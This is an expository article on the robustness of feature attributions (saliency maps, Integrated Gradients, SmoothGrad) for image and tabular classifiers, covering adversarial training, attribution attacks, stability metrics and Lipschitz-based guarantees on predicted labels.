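# Attribution robustness as Lipschitz continuity, and its relation to prediction robustness

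## Attributions, adversarial examples and adversarial training

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores form a heat map over the picture. An attribution is robust, roughly, when small changes to the input leave it almost unchanged. Researchers commonly express this as a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A prediction is robust when small changes to the input leave the predicted label unchanged. The attribution can change completely even when the label stays the same. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) argue that a small perturbation should not change the attribution much if it leaves the decision unchanged, but that a perturbation that flips the decision should change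 the attribution substantially.

### Three attributions

Write f(x) for the score that a classifier computes for its predicted class at input x, and g(x) for the attribution. The simplest attribution is the saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + c, where the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near any one input a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. Hence

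g(x) = ∇f(x).

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of its entries, but Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) keep the signs in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, as do the formulas here.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of x, and this causes trouble when the function goes flat. Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only thing that could have raised the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate Integrated Gradients (IG). IG needs a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such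 as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from b to x and multiplies each average by the difference in that feature:

gᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt.

For the flat function with b = 0 and x = 2, the average slope is 1/2 and the difference is 2, so the score is 1. That is exactly the rise in the output. The match is no accident, because IG satisfies an axiom called completeness:

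g₁(x) + … + g_d(x) = f(x) − f(b).

IG scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a score meaning. Saliency maps lack it. In exchange, IG depends on the baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

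SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that saliency maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and proposed to average them over n noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + zₖ), with each zₖ drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ.

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range worked well for their image network, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged both by eye, since there was no ground truth for how the map should look.

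The function f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0), shows how the three differ. A single ReLU can express it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Sundararajan and colleagues discuss it at the input (1, 3). The first feature is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline, so the gradient is (1, 0) throughout and IG is (1, 0), which sums to the output of 1. For SmoothGrad with σ = 1, the noise makes the second feature the smaller one in about 8% of copies. The table adds two inputs that lie close together on either side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

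| Input | Output | Saliency map | IG | SmoothGrad, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.92, 0.08) |
| (1, 1.1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| (1.1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.47, 0.53) |

Between the last two inputs, each feature changes by 0.1 and the output stays the same, yet the saliency map and IG shift the entire score from one feature to the other. SmoothGrad barely changes. Both IG vectors satisfy completeness, so completeness does not prevent the jump.

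### Norms, Lipschitz constants and piecewise linear networks

A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The l_p norm of a vector v is ‖v‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, for p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and in the limit p → ∞ it is the largest absolute value. The l_p ball of radius ε around x contains every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. For example, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, an l_∞ ball with ε = 8 allows every pixel to change by up to 8 levels at once.

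Each norm has a dual norm, which gives the largest value a linear function w·v can take when v has norm at most 1. The dual of the l_p norm is the l_r norm with 1/p + 1/r = 1, so l_2 is its own dual and the dual of l_∞ is l_1. The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. Suppose w has 10,000 entries of 0.01 each. Its l_2 norm is 1, but its l_1 norm is 100, so increasing every feature by 0.01 raises w·x by 1.

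The Lipschitz constant of a function h on a region is the smallest L for which

‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x″‖

for every pair of points in the region. It is local when the region is a ball around one input and global when the region is the whole input space. (Wang and colleagues use a slightly weaker local version, which fixes one of the two points at the centre of the ball.) For a differentiable function with a single output, L equals the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball. One direction follows from the mean value theorem: the change in f between two points is the gradient at some point between them, multiplied into the step, and this is at most the gradient's dual norm times the length of the step. For the other direction, go to the place where the dual norm is largest and take a very short step the steepest way. A bound on L is therefore a bound on the size of the gradient.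 It does not limit how quickly the gradient turns.

ReLU networks are an example of that gap. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the network computes a linear function. The input space splits into regions, and the gradient is constant inside each region and jumps at the border. In the example above, min(x₁, x₂), the diagonal separates two regions. This function has a global Lipschitz constant of 1 in the l_2 norm, but its gradient still jumps at the diagonal. For functions like this, the Lipschitz constant is still the largest dual norm of the gradient, taken over the points where the gradient exists.

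Real networks have far more borders. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two images that a person cannot tell apart. The classifier labelled every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated by amounts that were large even compared with the largest entry of the gradient.

### Adversarial examples and two ways to train against them

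An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from an ordinary one but that the model misclassifies. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network normally on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack that changed every pixel's value in the direction that raised the loss.

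Their remedy was to train on the worst input in the ball instead of the original one. With θ for the model's parameters, y for the true label and ℓ for the loss, adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ].

In the two training objectives f stands for the model's full vector of outputs. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

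x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ℓ) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. The training step then updates θ on the perturbed input as if it were ordinary data. The method rests on an empirical finding: restarts from many random points reached different maxima with very similar loss values, which suggested that a gradient-based attacker would not find much worse. This is evidence and not a guarantee.

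On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, their 2017 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy. It also required enough network capacity, since small networks trained against PGD learned nothing useful and predicted one fixed class.

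Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that price an explicit setting. They split the robust error into two parts, the ordinary error and the share of correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each:

min over θ of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) ].

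The first term fits the labels. The second compares the model's outputs at x and at a neighbour x′ without using the label, which is the main difference from adversarial training. The second term is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are; *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives TRADES in that form. The search for x′ has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because the gap between the outputs is smallest at x itself and the gradient there is zero.

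The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. As they raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. With a larger network and β = 6, they reported 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step attack, against 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Both objectives constrain the model's outputs within the ball, but neither includes the attribution.

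### The attribution attack

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, applied adversarial attacks to explanations. An attribution attack seeks a perturbation δ that makes g(x + δ) as different as possible from g(x), while keeping ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the predicted label unchanged. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, illustrate the practical risk with a chest X-ray of a COVID-19 patient. After an invisible perturbation, the model still detects the infection, but the attribution map highlights other parts of the image, directing a physician to the wrong places.

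Ghorbani and colleagues defined three attacks, which measure the change in the map differently. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the k features that originally ranked highest. The mass-center attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and the targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region that the attacker chooses. All three work much like PGD, with up to 300 small signed steps and a clip to the l_∞ ball, and they return the image whose map changed most among those that kept the label. Each step needs the derivative of the attribution, which involves a second derivative of the network. In a ReLU network, this second derivative is zero inside every linear region. They therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network with a smooth approximation of ReLU, then gave the resulting images to the original network.

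The models were standard image classifiers trained without adversarial training: SqueezeNet, a compact network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 73% accuracy. On 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, the researchers attacked saliency maps, IG and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input back through the layers. They measured the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps, and how many of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The top-k and mass-center attacks lowered both measures far more than random noise did, while the confidence of the predictions hardly changed. In one targeted case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but all three maps highlighted a cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three to attack, but the attacks succeeded against it too.

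As a baseline for the attack, the researchers shifted every pixel by plus or minus 8 at random. After this change alone, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000, for all three methods. However, the noise did not much alter the overall shape of the maps, so top-1,000 overlap is a severe measure that counts local reshuffling as loss. The movement of the maps' centre of mass agreed better with what people saw.

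Their explanation runs through the input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the input. For a small perturbation,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ.

A linear model has H = 0 and is immune. In the slightly more complex model f(x) = s(w·x), where s is a curved function, every saliency score changes by the relative amount (w·δ) · s″/s′. Choosing δ = ε · sign(w) makes w·δ equal to ε‖w‖₁, the dual norm again, which grows with the number of features. This fits the finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet's. However, every score in this toy model changes by the same factor, so the ranking of features stays the same, and so does the map once the scores are normalized, as they were in that study. To reorder the features, the gradient has to change direction, which requires a network that combines at least two different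 weight vectors, as min(x₁, x₂) does.

In the toy model, the perturbation that most changes the attribution is also the one that most changes the prediction. This does not hold in deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two perturbation directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

They traced the problem to the network's gradient, which had changed between the original image and the perturbed one. A saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one point, and it was correct at both images. They therefore suggested leaving the attribution method alone and either discretizing the inputs or training the network in a way that constrains its non-linearity.

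## Ways to define a robust attribution

Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much their attacks changed attributions by rank correlation, by the overlap of the top pixels and by how far the centre of mass moved. These measures did not always agree, so a definition of robustness has to specify how to compare two attributions. It also has to specify which neighbouring inputs count, and whether the worst neighbour or the average one matters.

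### The Lipschitz ratio

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, started from the demand that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They gave two reasons for it. An explanation that claims to hold around a point should stay roughly constant there, and anyone who wants to use a simple explanation in place of the complex model near x needs it to work for the neighbours of x too. Their measure is the largest ratio, within a ball around x, of the change in attribution to the change in input:

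L̂(x) = max over x′ in the ball of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂.

The measure is local because we shouldn't expect two very different inputs to have the same explanation. For categorical data, where tiny perturbations make no sense, it takes the maximum over the other test examples within ε of x.

Finding the maximum is hard because many attribution methods are not differentiable end to end, which rules out gradient ascent. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimization, which fits a fast statistical model to the values found so far and uses it to pick the next point to try. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. Neither of these two methods needs the model's gradients. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing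 a payoff among players.

In their 2018 experiments, every method had poor robustness, and methods that query the model on perturbed inputs were less stable than methods that use gradients. On MNIST digits, LIME's maps changed most, which the researchers attributed to its scoring whole patches of the image at once. Even Gaussian noise, with no search for a worst-case perturbation, dramatically changed the maps of LIME and occlusion (which covers parts of the image and records the drop in output) while barely changing the predicted probability. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a perturbation that produced a very different saliency map but changed the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

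The smaller search budget makes that last finding more credible, since a shorter search tends to miss large ratios and so makes LIME and SHAP look more robust. The scale of the scores is a bigger worry. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten leaves its maps looking the same but raises L̂ tenfold. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola said that no single value of L̂ is ideal and used it only to compare methods, but differences in scale distort those comparisons.

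Wang and colleagues turned a bound on the same ratio into a definition. An attribution is (λ, δ)-locally robust at x if

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ₚ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖ₚ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ δ,

and λ-globally robust if the inequality holds for every x′ in the input space. With the same ball and norm, the smallest λ that works is the true maximum that L̂ estimates. A search can miss the worst neighbour, so L̂ can only fall short of λ. A large L̂ proves that an attribution is fragile, but a small one does not prove that it is robust.

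Neither formula requires x′ to have the same label as x, although an attribution attack does. This matters near a decision boundary, because the attribution for a point on the other side may explain a different class. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) restates the ratio with the same-label condition added.

### The size of the change

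Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution anywhere within radius r:

SENS(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖.

If the attribution is Lipschitz with constant λ in that ball, then SENS(x) ≤ λr. The reverse does not hold, because an attribution that jumps by 0.01 between two nearly identical inputs has no finite λ, yet the jump adds only 0.01 to the max-sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues pointed out that for the gradients of ReLU networks, the Lipschitz value can be infinite while the max-sensitivity stays finite. They also valued max-sensitivity because random sampling estimates it reliably.

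Max-sensitivity is the relevant measure for an attacker with a budget of r, because it is how far the map can move in total. The constant λ is a rate, and the neighbour that attains it may be so close to x that the map has hardly moved. But λ gives a guarantee at every distance smaller than r, whereas a value of max-sensitivity means little without its radius.

### Angles and rankings

Most people never see the raw scores. They see a heat map that the software has rescaled, or a short list of the most important features, and several measures compare only that. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two maps:

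1 − g(x)·g(x′) / (‖g(x)‖₂ ‖g(x′)‖₂).

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that the two maps have in common. Spearman's rank correlation compares the features' positions in the two rankings, and Kendall's is based on how many pairs of features have the same order in both. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's measure as the proportion of pairs in the same order. The usual coefficient also subtracts the proportion in the opposite order, so a value reported as 0.9 under the paper's definition would be 0.8 under the usual one.

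Suppose the original attribution of four features is (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The table compares three other maps with it.

| Second map | l_2 distance | Cosine distance | Top-2 overlap | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 50% | 5 of 6 |
| (1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.88 | 0 | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| (2.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0) | 1.44 | 0.18 | 100% | 6 of 6 |

The map nearest in l_2 distance is the only one that changes the top two features. Doubling every score moves the map six times as far but does not change the angle or the ranking. In the last row, one feature has almost all of the attribution, but the ranking measures do not change.

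Wang and colleagues added cosine distance to their metrics because its range does not depend on the number of features, which makes datasets comparable, and because it increases with l_2 distance. The second reason holds only for maps of equal length. For two maps of length 1, the squared l_2 distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. When lengths differ, one pair of maps can have a higher cosine distance but a lower l_2 distance than another pair, as the first two rows show.

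*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) builds on the mismatch in the first row. It compares two perturbed saliency maps for tabular data and two for an image. For the tabular data, the map closer to the original in l_p distance kept 67% of the top 3 features, while the farther one kept 100%. For the image, the closer map kept 36% of the top 50 pixels, while the farther one kept 92%. An l_p norm weights all features equally, so a small change spread over the whole map counts the same as a small change concentrated on two nearly tied features.

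What protects the order of two features is the gap between their scores, gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x). A change in the attribution of l_2 length c can alter this gap by at most √2·c, when it lowers one score and raises the other equally. So if the attribution is (λ, ε)-locally robust in the l_2 norm, features i and j keep their order throughout the ball whenever

gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x) > √2 · λ · ε.

In the table's example, the gap between the second and third features is 0.1, and a change of length 0.071 is enough to make them tie. To tell whether the ranking is stable, we therefore need to know the gaps as well as a bound on λ.

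Chen and colleagues put the gap into their definition, ranking thickness. Take a random neighbour x′ and walk in a straight line from x to x′. The thickness of a pair (i, j) is the share of the walk on which feature i still scores at least as high as feature j, averaged over the neighbours. A thickness of 1 means that the order never flips. Since a yes-or-no count has no useful gradient, they also defined a relaxed version that averages the gap itself, and for the top k features they averaged that over all k(d − k) pairs of a top feature and another one, where d is the number of features. To first order, the relaxed thickness is at least

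gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x) − (ε/2) · ‖∇gᵢ(x) − ∇gⱼ(x)‖₂.

For saliency maps, ∇gᵢ is a row of the input Hessian. Reducing the curvature shrinks the second part of the bound but does not change the gap between attributions, so features with tied attributions stay vulnerable. Chen and colleagues later trained models to widen these gaps as well.

Rankings can also be too sensitive: noise can reshuffle the top pixels without changing what a viewer sees, as the random-noise baseline of Ghorbani and colleagues already showed. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Kamath, Deshpande and Balasubramanian for the finding that the usual metrics are sensitive to random input changes that reveal little about the attribution method. Locality-aware metrics correct for this by counting a top pixel as kept when the other map has a top pixel nearby. If a map traces a vertical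 edge one pixel wide and the edge moves one pixel to the right, the ordinary top-k overlap is zero, but with a window that reaches one pixel in each direction it is 100%. The evaluator must also choose the window size, and the correction works only for data in which neighbouring features are related, which adjacent columns of a credit record may not be.

### Taking the model's behaviour into account

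All of these measures assume that nearby inputs should have the same explanation. Agarwal and colleagues objected that a model can behave very differently on two nearby inputs with the same label. They trained a small network to separate two classes arranged in circles and perturbed a point slightly. Every perturbed copy kept the label, but in the hidden layer some lay far from the original and close to points of the other class. They argued that a faithful explanation should change between such inputs, and that a metric should not penalize it for changing.

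Their answer was to divide the change in the attribution by the change in the model. Relative output stability is

ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(g(x) − g(x′)) / g(x)‖ₚ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ₚ, ε_min),

where x′ ranges over neighbours with the same label, h gives the model's logits (its scores before they become probabilities), the inner division goes feature by feature, and ε_min is a small floor that prevents division by zero. Two companion measures have the same numerator. Relative input stability divides by the relative change in the input, and relative representation stability by the relative change in a hidden layer. For all three, higher values mean less stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still sets out the same three in its account of earlier work.

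Lipschitz constants relate input, representation and output stability. If the hidden layer changes by at most L₁ times the change in the input, then input stability is at most L₁ times representation stability, up to a rescaling factor. Similarly, representation stability is at most L₂ times output stability, up to a rescaling factor, where L₂ is the Lipschitz constant of the output layer. In tests on a network trained on income data, the bound on input stability averaged 233% above the measured values.

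Agarwal and colleagues then compared seven explanation methods, including a random control, on datasets of credit, bail and income records. They took 100 test points from each dataset and perturbed each point 50 times. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, ahead of the other methods by 12.7% on average, but no method was completely stable. The lead is modest, and the 2022 study used small models on tabular data.

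The formula's inner division is undefined when a feature has a score of zero. Doubling all the logits doesn't change the labels or the relative change in a saliency map, but it halves ROS because the denominator is an absolute difference. If a model's outputs barely change within the ball, the denominator is small, so the model can score badly even if its attributions change little. This complicates comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

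A deeper problem is that a function can behave differently at two inputs and still give the same output. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), the saliency maps at (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) each contain a zero score, so ROS as it stands is undefined. Dividing by the length of the whole map would avoid that, but the output is 1 at both inputs, so the denominator would fall to the floor ε_min and make ROS very large. The saliency map is nevertheless right to jump, because the function depends on a different feature at each input. The hidden representation does reflect this change, since the unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) goes from 0 to 0.1.

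Kiourti and colleagues went further in December 2025 and tried to take the model's own robustness out of the measurement altogether. They count x̃ as similar to x if it lies within l_2 distance ρ and its logit for the predicted class differs by at most δ. Their output similarity-based robustness is the average change in the attribution over such inputs:

OSR(x) = E[ ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖₂ ], with ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ and |f(x̃) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

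A lower value is better. To find similar inputs, they trained a generative adversarial network on about 1,500 copies of the image, with an extra loss on the logit. In such a network, a generator makes images and a second network classifies images as real or generated. They found random noise unsuitable. In one example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value changed the label in about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it in 85%.

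Kiourti and colleagues compared OSR with an ordinary sensitivity measure, using a well-trained and a badly trained model on each of three image datasets. The ordinary measure ranked the attribution methods differently on the two models. On CIFAR-10, for example, Integrated Gradients came last on the good model (83.9% accuracy) and fourth on the bad one (56.9%). OSR gave the same ranking on both. They concluded that OSR exposes the weaknesses of the attribution method rather than those of the network.

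The evidence is weaker than that. OSR is an unnormalized distance, so a method with small scores tends to rank well on any model, which would also produce a constant order. The inputs may also violate the definition, because the logit term in the published loss disappears once the logit has dropped by δ or more. The loss therefore rewards drops of at least δ, while the definition requires drops of at most δ. OSR also fails to separate the attribution method from the model on the min function. The two inputs above have identical logits and count as similar, so OSR counts the jump against the method even though it comes from the model.

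### Random samples and worst cases

Most of these definitions contain a maximum over a ball, which researchers in practice replace with a maximum over a few points. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports figures for the same attributions under both random perturbations and an attack, which show how much the choice of points matters.

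ERIG follows the same straight path as Integrated Gradients. At each step, it squares the gradient's entries, divides them by a temperature τ and applies a softmax to get positive weights that sum to 1. It then splits the change in the model's output over that step among the features according to these weights. A low τ assigns nearly all of the change to the few features with the steepest gradients, while a high τ spreads it almost evenly.

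For the random estimate, they drew 50 perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel value for each of 100 ImageNet images. For the attack, they ran projected gradient ascent from three starting points, with 100 steps each, to maximize the cosine distance between the maps without changing the label. The table shows max-sensitivity for three of their six networks. The values under attack are medians over images.

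| Network | IG, random | IG, attacked | ERIG, random | ERIG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 2.04 | 0.000086 | 0.00013 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 1.27 | 0.000067 | 0.00090 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 1.29 | 0.00030 | 0.00032 |

Across all six networks, the attack moved IG between 1.8 and 3.7 times as far as the random perturbations did. For ERIG on EfficientNet, the factor was 13. Random sampling therefore understated the worst case, by an amount that varied too much across methods and networks to correct with a fixed factor. But the attack also gives only a lower bound. On ResNet101, ERIG's relative input stability was 1.033 under attack and 1.066 under random perturbations, so the attack missed the maximum. The attack kept only three endpoints per image, and it maximized an angle while the metric measures a length.

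In high dimensions, random sampling has a further flaw, because nearly all the sampled points lie at the same distance from the input. A uniform random perturbation of up to 0.1 in a 224 by 224 colour image nearly always has an l_2 length of about 22.4. On ResNet101, max-sensitivity is 22.4 times the estimated Lipschitz ratio for IG, two of its variants and SmoothGrad. The sampled ratio is thus max-sensitivity divided by a near-constant, and it leaves out close neighbours, where the ratio for a ReLU network can be largest.

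The scale problem also arises here. On ResNet101, ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as IG by max-sensitivity under random perturbations, but about 28 times as stable by relative input stability, which Myana and colleagues computed by dividing by the length of the whole map. A 28-fold gain is still large, but most of the 8,000-fold gain reflects ERIG's smaller attribution scores.

### Three hard cases

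The first case is a constant attribution, which returns the same vector for every input. In the second, the gradient changes length but not direction. In the third, the input lies just beside a ReLU border, as with min(x₁, x₂) near the diagonal. The table gives the value of each measure for the saliency map in the second and third cases. In the third case, the neighbours lie on both sides of the border.

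| Measure | Constant attribution | Only the length changes | ReLU border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio, λ | 0 | above 0 | grows without limit |
| Max-sensitivity | 0 | above 0 | √2, however small the ball |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Relative output stability | 0 | above 0 | undefined, since one score is 0 |
| OSR | 0 | above 0 | about 0.71 |

In the toy model f(x) = s(w·x) from the discussion of attribution attacks, the saliency map can change only in length. Let s be the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability. Its slope falls from 0.197 at w·x = 1 to 0.045 at w·x = 3, so the saliency map loses 77% of its length. The l_2 measures count this as a change, which is a false alarm for anyone who looks only at rescaled heat maps. But if the attributions have units, as IG's do through completeness, the drop is a real change,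 and cosine distance and rankings don't detect it. The drop disappears if the attributions explain w·x instead of the probability, because the gradient is then w everywhere. A report of attribution robustness should therefore state whether the attributions explain the score or the probability.

The Lipschitz ratio grows without bound near the border. For x = (1, 1 + a) with a small positive a, the diagonal is a/√2 away and the saliency map differs by √2 across it, so the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 2/a. That is 20 for a = 0.1 and 2,000 for a = 0.001. No single λ therefore bounds the ratio for all inputs, and the local λ mostly measures the distance to the nearest border. Max-sensitivity does not grow beyond √2, but for an input right at the border it does not shrink with the ball either. OSR averages the jump over the neighbours, about half of which lie across the diagonal.

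IG fails in the same way here because its map also jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists IG as continuous in the input. This is true for models with continuous gradients but not for all ReLU networks, as the min function shows.

A constant attribution gets a perfect score on every measure in the table. Yeh and colleagues objected in 2019 that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity but explains nothing. ERIG comes close to this limit at high temperatures. As the temperature τ grows, every weight approaches 1/d and each feature's attribution approaches (f(x) − f(b))/d, so the map becomes flat and depends on the input only through the model's output. Myana and colleagues found that stability improved sharply as τ rose to about 3 and then levelled off, while at high temperatures the maps no longer distinguished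 informative features from uninformative ones.

### Robust and faithful

Constancy is not a fault in itself. The saliency map of a linear model is the same everywhere and exactly right. To tell that map from a useless constant, a measure has to compare the attribution with the model, and Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity for this. Draw a perturbation I from a chosen distribution, use the attribution to predict the change in output when I is subtracted from the input, and average the squared error:

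INFD(x) = E[ ( I·g(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ].

An attribution that always returns (1, 0) for min(x₁, x₂) is perfectly robust, but it is wrong on the half of the plane where x₂ < x₁. At (3, 1), for example, subtracting 0.5 from the second feature lowers the output by 0.5, but the constant attribution predicts no change. The saliency map is (0, 1) there and predicts the change exactly, so it is faithful even though it jumps at the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

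Another test replaces the model's weights with random values and checks that the attribution changes. A method that always returns the same attribution fails this test. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

A 2025 paper, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, uses "stability" for yet another property. An explanation is stable in this sense if the prediction stays the same when up to r more features are added to the set it selects. The stability rate is the probability that this happens. The definition involves only one attribution and a fixed input. LIME and SHAP can select largely the same features for an image and still have very different stability rates.

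In experiments, more robust methods have often been less faithful. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the least faithful. They measured fidelity by removing sets of features and correlating the drop in output with the features' total score. Myana and colleagues also found SmoothGrad more stable than IG on ResNet101, with a max-sensitivity of 0.139 against 0.687, but less faithful. When they revealed pixels in order of their scores and tracked the model's confidence, SmoothGrad scored 0.183 and IG 0.395. ERIG was far more stable than either, and its average lead in fidelity over the strongest rival across all networks was 0.44%.

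Yeh and colleagues showed that averaging an attribution over a small neighbourhood, as SmoothGrad does, can lower both sensitivity and infidelity if the averaging is moderate. Sarpong and Commey argue that the real tension is between fidelity to the model at x and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. For example, for the min function at (1, 1.1), the saliency map is (1, 0) and SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives (0.53, 0.47). Lowering the second feature by 0.05 leaves the output at 1, as the saliency map predicts. Lowering it by 0.5 instead reduces the output by 0.4, but the saliency map still predicts no change, while SmoothGrad predicts a fall of 0.235.

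## The argument from a Lipschitz model to robust attributions

Measuring the robustness of an attribution requires a search over neighbouring inputs, and the search can miss the worst one. The search would be unnecessary if some property of the model guaranteed robust attributions, and ideally the same property would also guarantee robust predictions. The usual candidate is the model's Lipschitz constant L. The argument is that if L is small, a small perturbation cannot change the label or greatly change the saliency map. The claim about labels is a theorem with a short proof. Wang and colleagues made the claim about saliency maps, but their proof supports only a much weaker statement.

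### Why a small constant protects the label

Suppose the top class scores m more than the runner-up, and suppose this gap is L-Lipschitz. A perturbation δ can shrink the gap by at most L · ‖δ‖, so the label stays the same whenever

‖δ‖ < m/L.

With m = 0.5 and L = 0.1, for example, no perturbation shorter than 5 changes the label.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a local version. They wrote the change in the gap between x and x + δ as an integral of the gap's gradient along the line between the two points, and bounded that gradient by its largest dual norm within a ball of radius R. Such a bound covers nothing outside the ball, so the guarantee becomes

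‖δ‖ₚ ≤ min(m/L_R, R),

where L_R is the largest dual norm in the ball. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own gap and its own constant, and the smallest of the resulting radii counts. For a linear classifier, the radius is exact: a step of length m/L in the steepest direction reaches the decision boundary.

Hein and Andriushchenko preferred local constants because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. In their experiments, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than global bounds would have given.

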